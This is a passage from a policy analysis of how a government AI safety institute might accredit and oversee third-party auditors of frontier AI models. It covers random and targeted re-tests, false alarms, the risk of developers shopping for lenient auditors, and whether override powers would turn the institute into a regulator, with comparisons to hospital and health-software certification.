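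Targeting re-tests makes the institute less neutral, because it chooses whom to check and a developer can complain of being singled out. Auditors might also learn which audits the institute ignores. Publishing the selection rule would answer the complaint, and choosing some re-tests at random would mean that any audit could be checked. With six targeted re-tests and two chosen at random from the rest, the institute would catch 1.1 wrong passes on average, with a 78% chance of catching at least one. It could also re-test all of the most capable models, since there are few, and sample only the others.

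In the table, re-testing every pass appears to work better than having the institute run all the tests, because two organisations look at each system that passes. This holds only if they miss different things. An institute that tested all 40 systems would miss one of the ten bad ones. If that one is also among the three that the auditors missed, re-testing all 33 passes would still leave one wrong certificate. Auditors and institutes that share methods and training will probably miss some of the same problems, so an institute's own tests should not simply repeat the auditor's.

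The institute's re-tests can also produce false alarms. Suppose it wrongly fails 5% of the sound systems it re-tests. About seven of its eight random re-tests a year are of sound systems, so each year it would wrongly fail about 0.4 sound systems and correctly fail 0.7 unsound ones. More than a third of the certificates it overturned would have been correct. An institute should therefore repeat its own test and hear the developer's side before overturning a certificate.

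### Blame without power

One objection to accrediting auditors is that people will blame the institute for disasters it could not prevent. They could easily take a government's approval of an auditor as approval of every model the auditor passes. If one of those models helped criminals shut down a hospital, few people would care that the institute had never tested it.

This is probably true, and some of the blame would be fair, since an accreditor that faced no blame would have less reason to choose auditors carefully. It would be unfair in the case in the first row of the table, where an institute that can only suspend auditors may know that a certificate is wrong and have to leave it in force. Such an institute should at least have a duty to publish what it found and to tell a body that can act.

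Clear records would help the public blame the right organisation. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker that shows each company's lead auditor and its recent conclusions. NTIA also suggested a national registry of AI audits in *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024). An institute could defend itself after an accident if the record showed who issued the certificate, who checked the auditor and what powers each had.

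The greater danger is that the developer could escape blame. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could do more to protect AI companies than people. A developer that had hidden a weakness from its auditor could point to the auditor's credential, and the auditor could point to the institute. Accreditation should therefore leave the developer's legal responsibility unchanged.

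### Will developers pick the most lenient auditor?

A developer that chooses its own auditor can look for one that barely meets the accreditor's minimum, as Scholl warned about IVOs. Stein and colleagues point out that an auditor appointed by a public body can instead win its next job by doing good work.

An institute could try to expose lenient auditors by publishing its re-test results for each firm, but the hospital figures show how slow this would be. The Joint Commission, which inspects more than four-fifths of the privately inspected hospitals, missed serious deficiencies in 42% of its 2019 re-tests, and its smaller competitor DNV missed them in 43%. These rates give no sign that hospitals favoured the more lenient organisation, but DNV's rests on seven re-tests, and one more miss would have raised it to 57%. In the invented example, four auditors sharing the work equally would each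 face about two re-tests a year, so it could take a decade to tell a lenient firm from an unlucky one.

Rules on contracts and fees can remove some of the pressure. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms. They also mention limits used in other professions, where getting 10% or 15% of annual fees from one client can count as a threat to a firm's independence. They acknowledge that specialists in frontier AI might find it hard to stay below such a limit because the field has so few clients.

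The better response is to take the choice of evaluator away from developers, as the Gujarat trial did. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body that would both accredit and fund evaluators. Evaluators would then no longer need to please developers, but they might hesitate to contradict the one organisation that provided both their credential and their income. An institute that assigned auditors would also have some influence over verdicts, since auditors differ in strictness. Choosing auditors at random from those qualified for the job would preserve most of the institute's neutrality.

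### Would an accreditor expose its own auditors?

An institute could avoid embarrassment over an auditor it had accredited by re-testing only easy cases or settling problems with the auditor in private.

CMS has the same temptation, but it still publishes unflattering figures about the organisations it approves because federal law requires an annual report to Congress on their performance. A similar duty would suit an AI institute, with fixed deadlines, because a four-year-old report on AI auditors would be nearly useless. CMS's report on its oversight in fiscal year 2021 is dated August 2025, a delay that CMS attributes to the pandemic.

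Somebody else could also do the re-tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first, and recommend that every auditor document its methods well enough to allow this. Competing auditors may go easy on one another, so the institute would have to choose the second auditor and re-test some of its work too. For the overseeing body, they propose a board with many members from outside both AI and auditing, whom several governments could appoint and remove. That would make it harder for one government to suppress a bad result, but could also make the board slower to agree.

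### Does an override turn the institute into a regulator?

If developers need a certificate before they can release a model, an institute that can cancel certificates can stop a release. It would then be a regulator in practice, and would lose the neutrality it sought by leaving verdicts to others. If certificates are voluntary, cancelling one only withdraws an endorsement, although customers and insurers may still insist on a certificate.

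In the United States, a federal office known as ONC authorises private organisations to certify the software that holds patients' medical records. In 2016 it gave itself the power to examine certified products directly and to suspend or terminate their certificates. According to ONC (2016), it needed these powers because certifiers might lack the expertise for a complicated fault, or a fault might involve products that several of them had certified. ONC might also hold confidential information that it could not share with a certifier. A safety institute would have this last problem if it learned from secret intelligence that criminals had found a way to misuse a certified model.

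Critics objected that ONC would have wide discretion without predictable rules, which could lead to arbitrary decisions and discourage innovation. Some, mainly software developers, also disputed that Congress had given it the authority. ONC insisted that Congress had, but it narrowed the power to cases where a product might be causing a serious risk to public health or safety, or where practical obstacles kept the certifier from dealing with the fault. It dropped plans to act solely because of threats to patients' privacy or rising costs, which it left to other agencies. Developers could appeal, and ONC would not hold them responsible for faults beyond their reasonable control.

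The narrower power has lasted. In its *Certification Criteria Compliance Dates Enforcement Discretion Notice*, about deadlines in early 2026, ASTP/ONC promised not to use it against developers up to two months late with certain updates, and not to penalise certifiers over the same updates. An overseer can evidently keep the power to override verdicts for years and leave most of them to others. But the notice also shows that when an overseer has this power, not using it becomes a decision. If an institute can cancel any certificate, people will ask why it let a particular one stand.

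Giving the override to a separate regulator would avoid this. The institute would re-test the model and publish or report its findings, and the regulator would decide whether the certificate still had legal effect. NTIA took a compatible view in 2024, when it recommended government recognition of auditors' credentials but held that audits do not make regulatory inspection less important. This arrangement would be slower, and the regulator might ignore the institute, as the FAA ignored the advice on cargo fires. An institute could therefore keep a narrow emergency power that applies only to serious danger, lasts no more than a few weeks and allows a quick appeal. Britain has no regulator for frontier AI, so the institute there would have nobody to refer a wrong certificate to and could do little more than publish the re-test.
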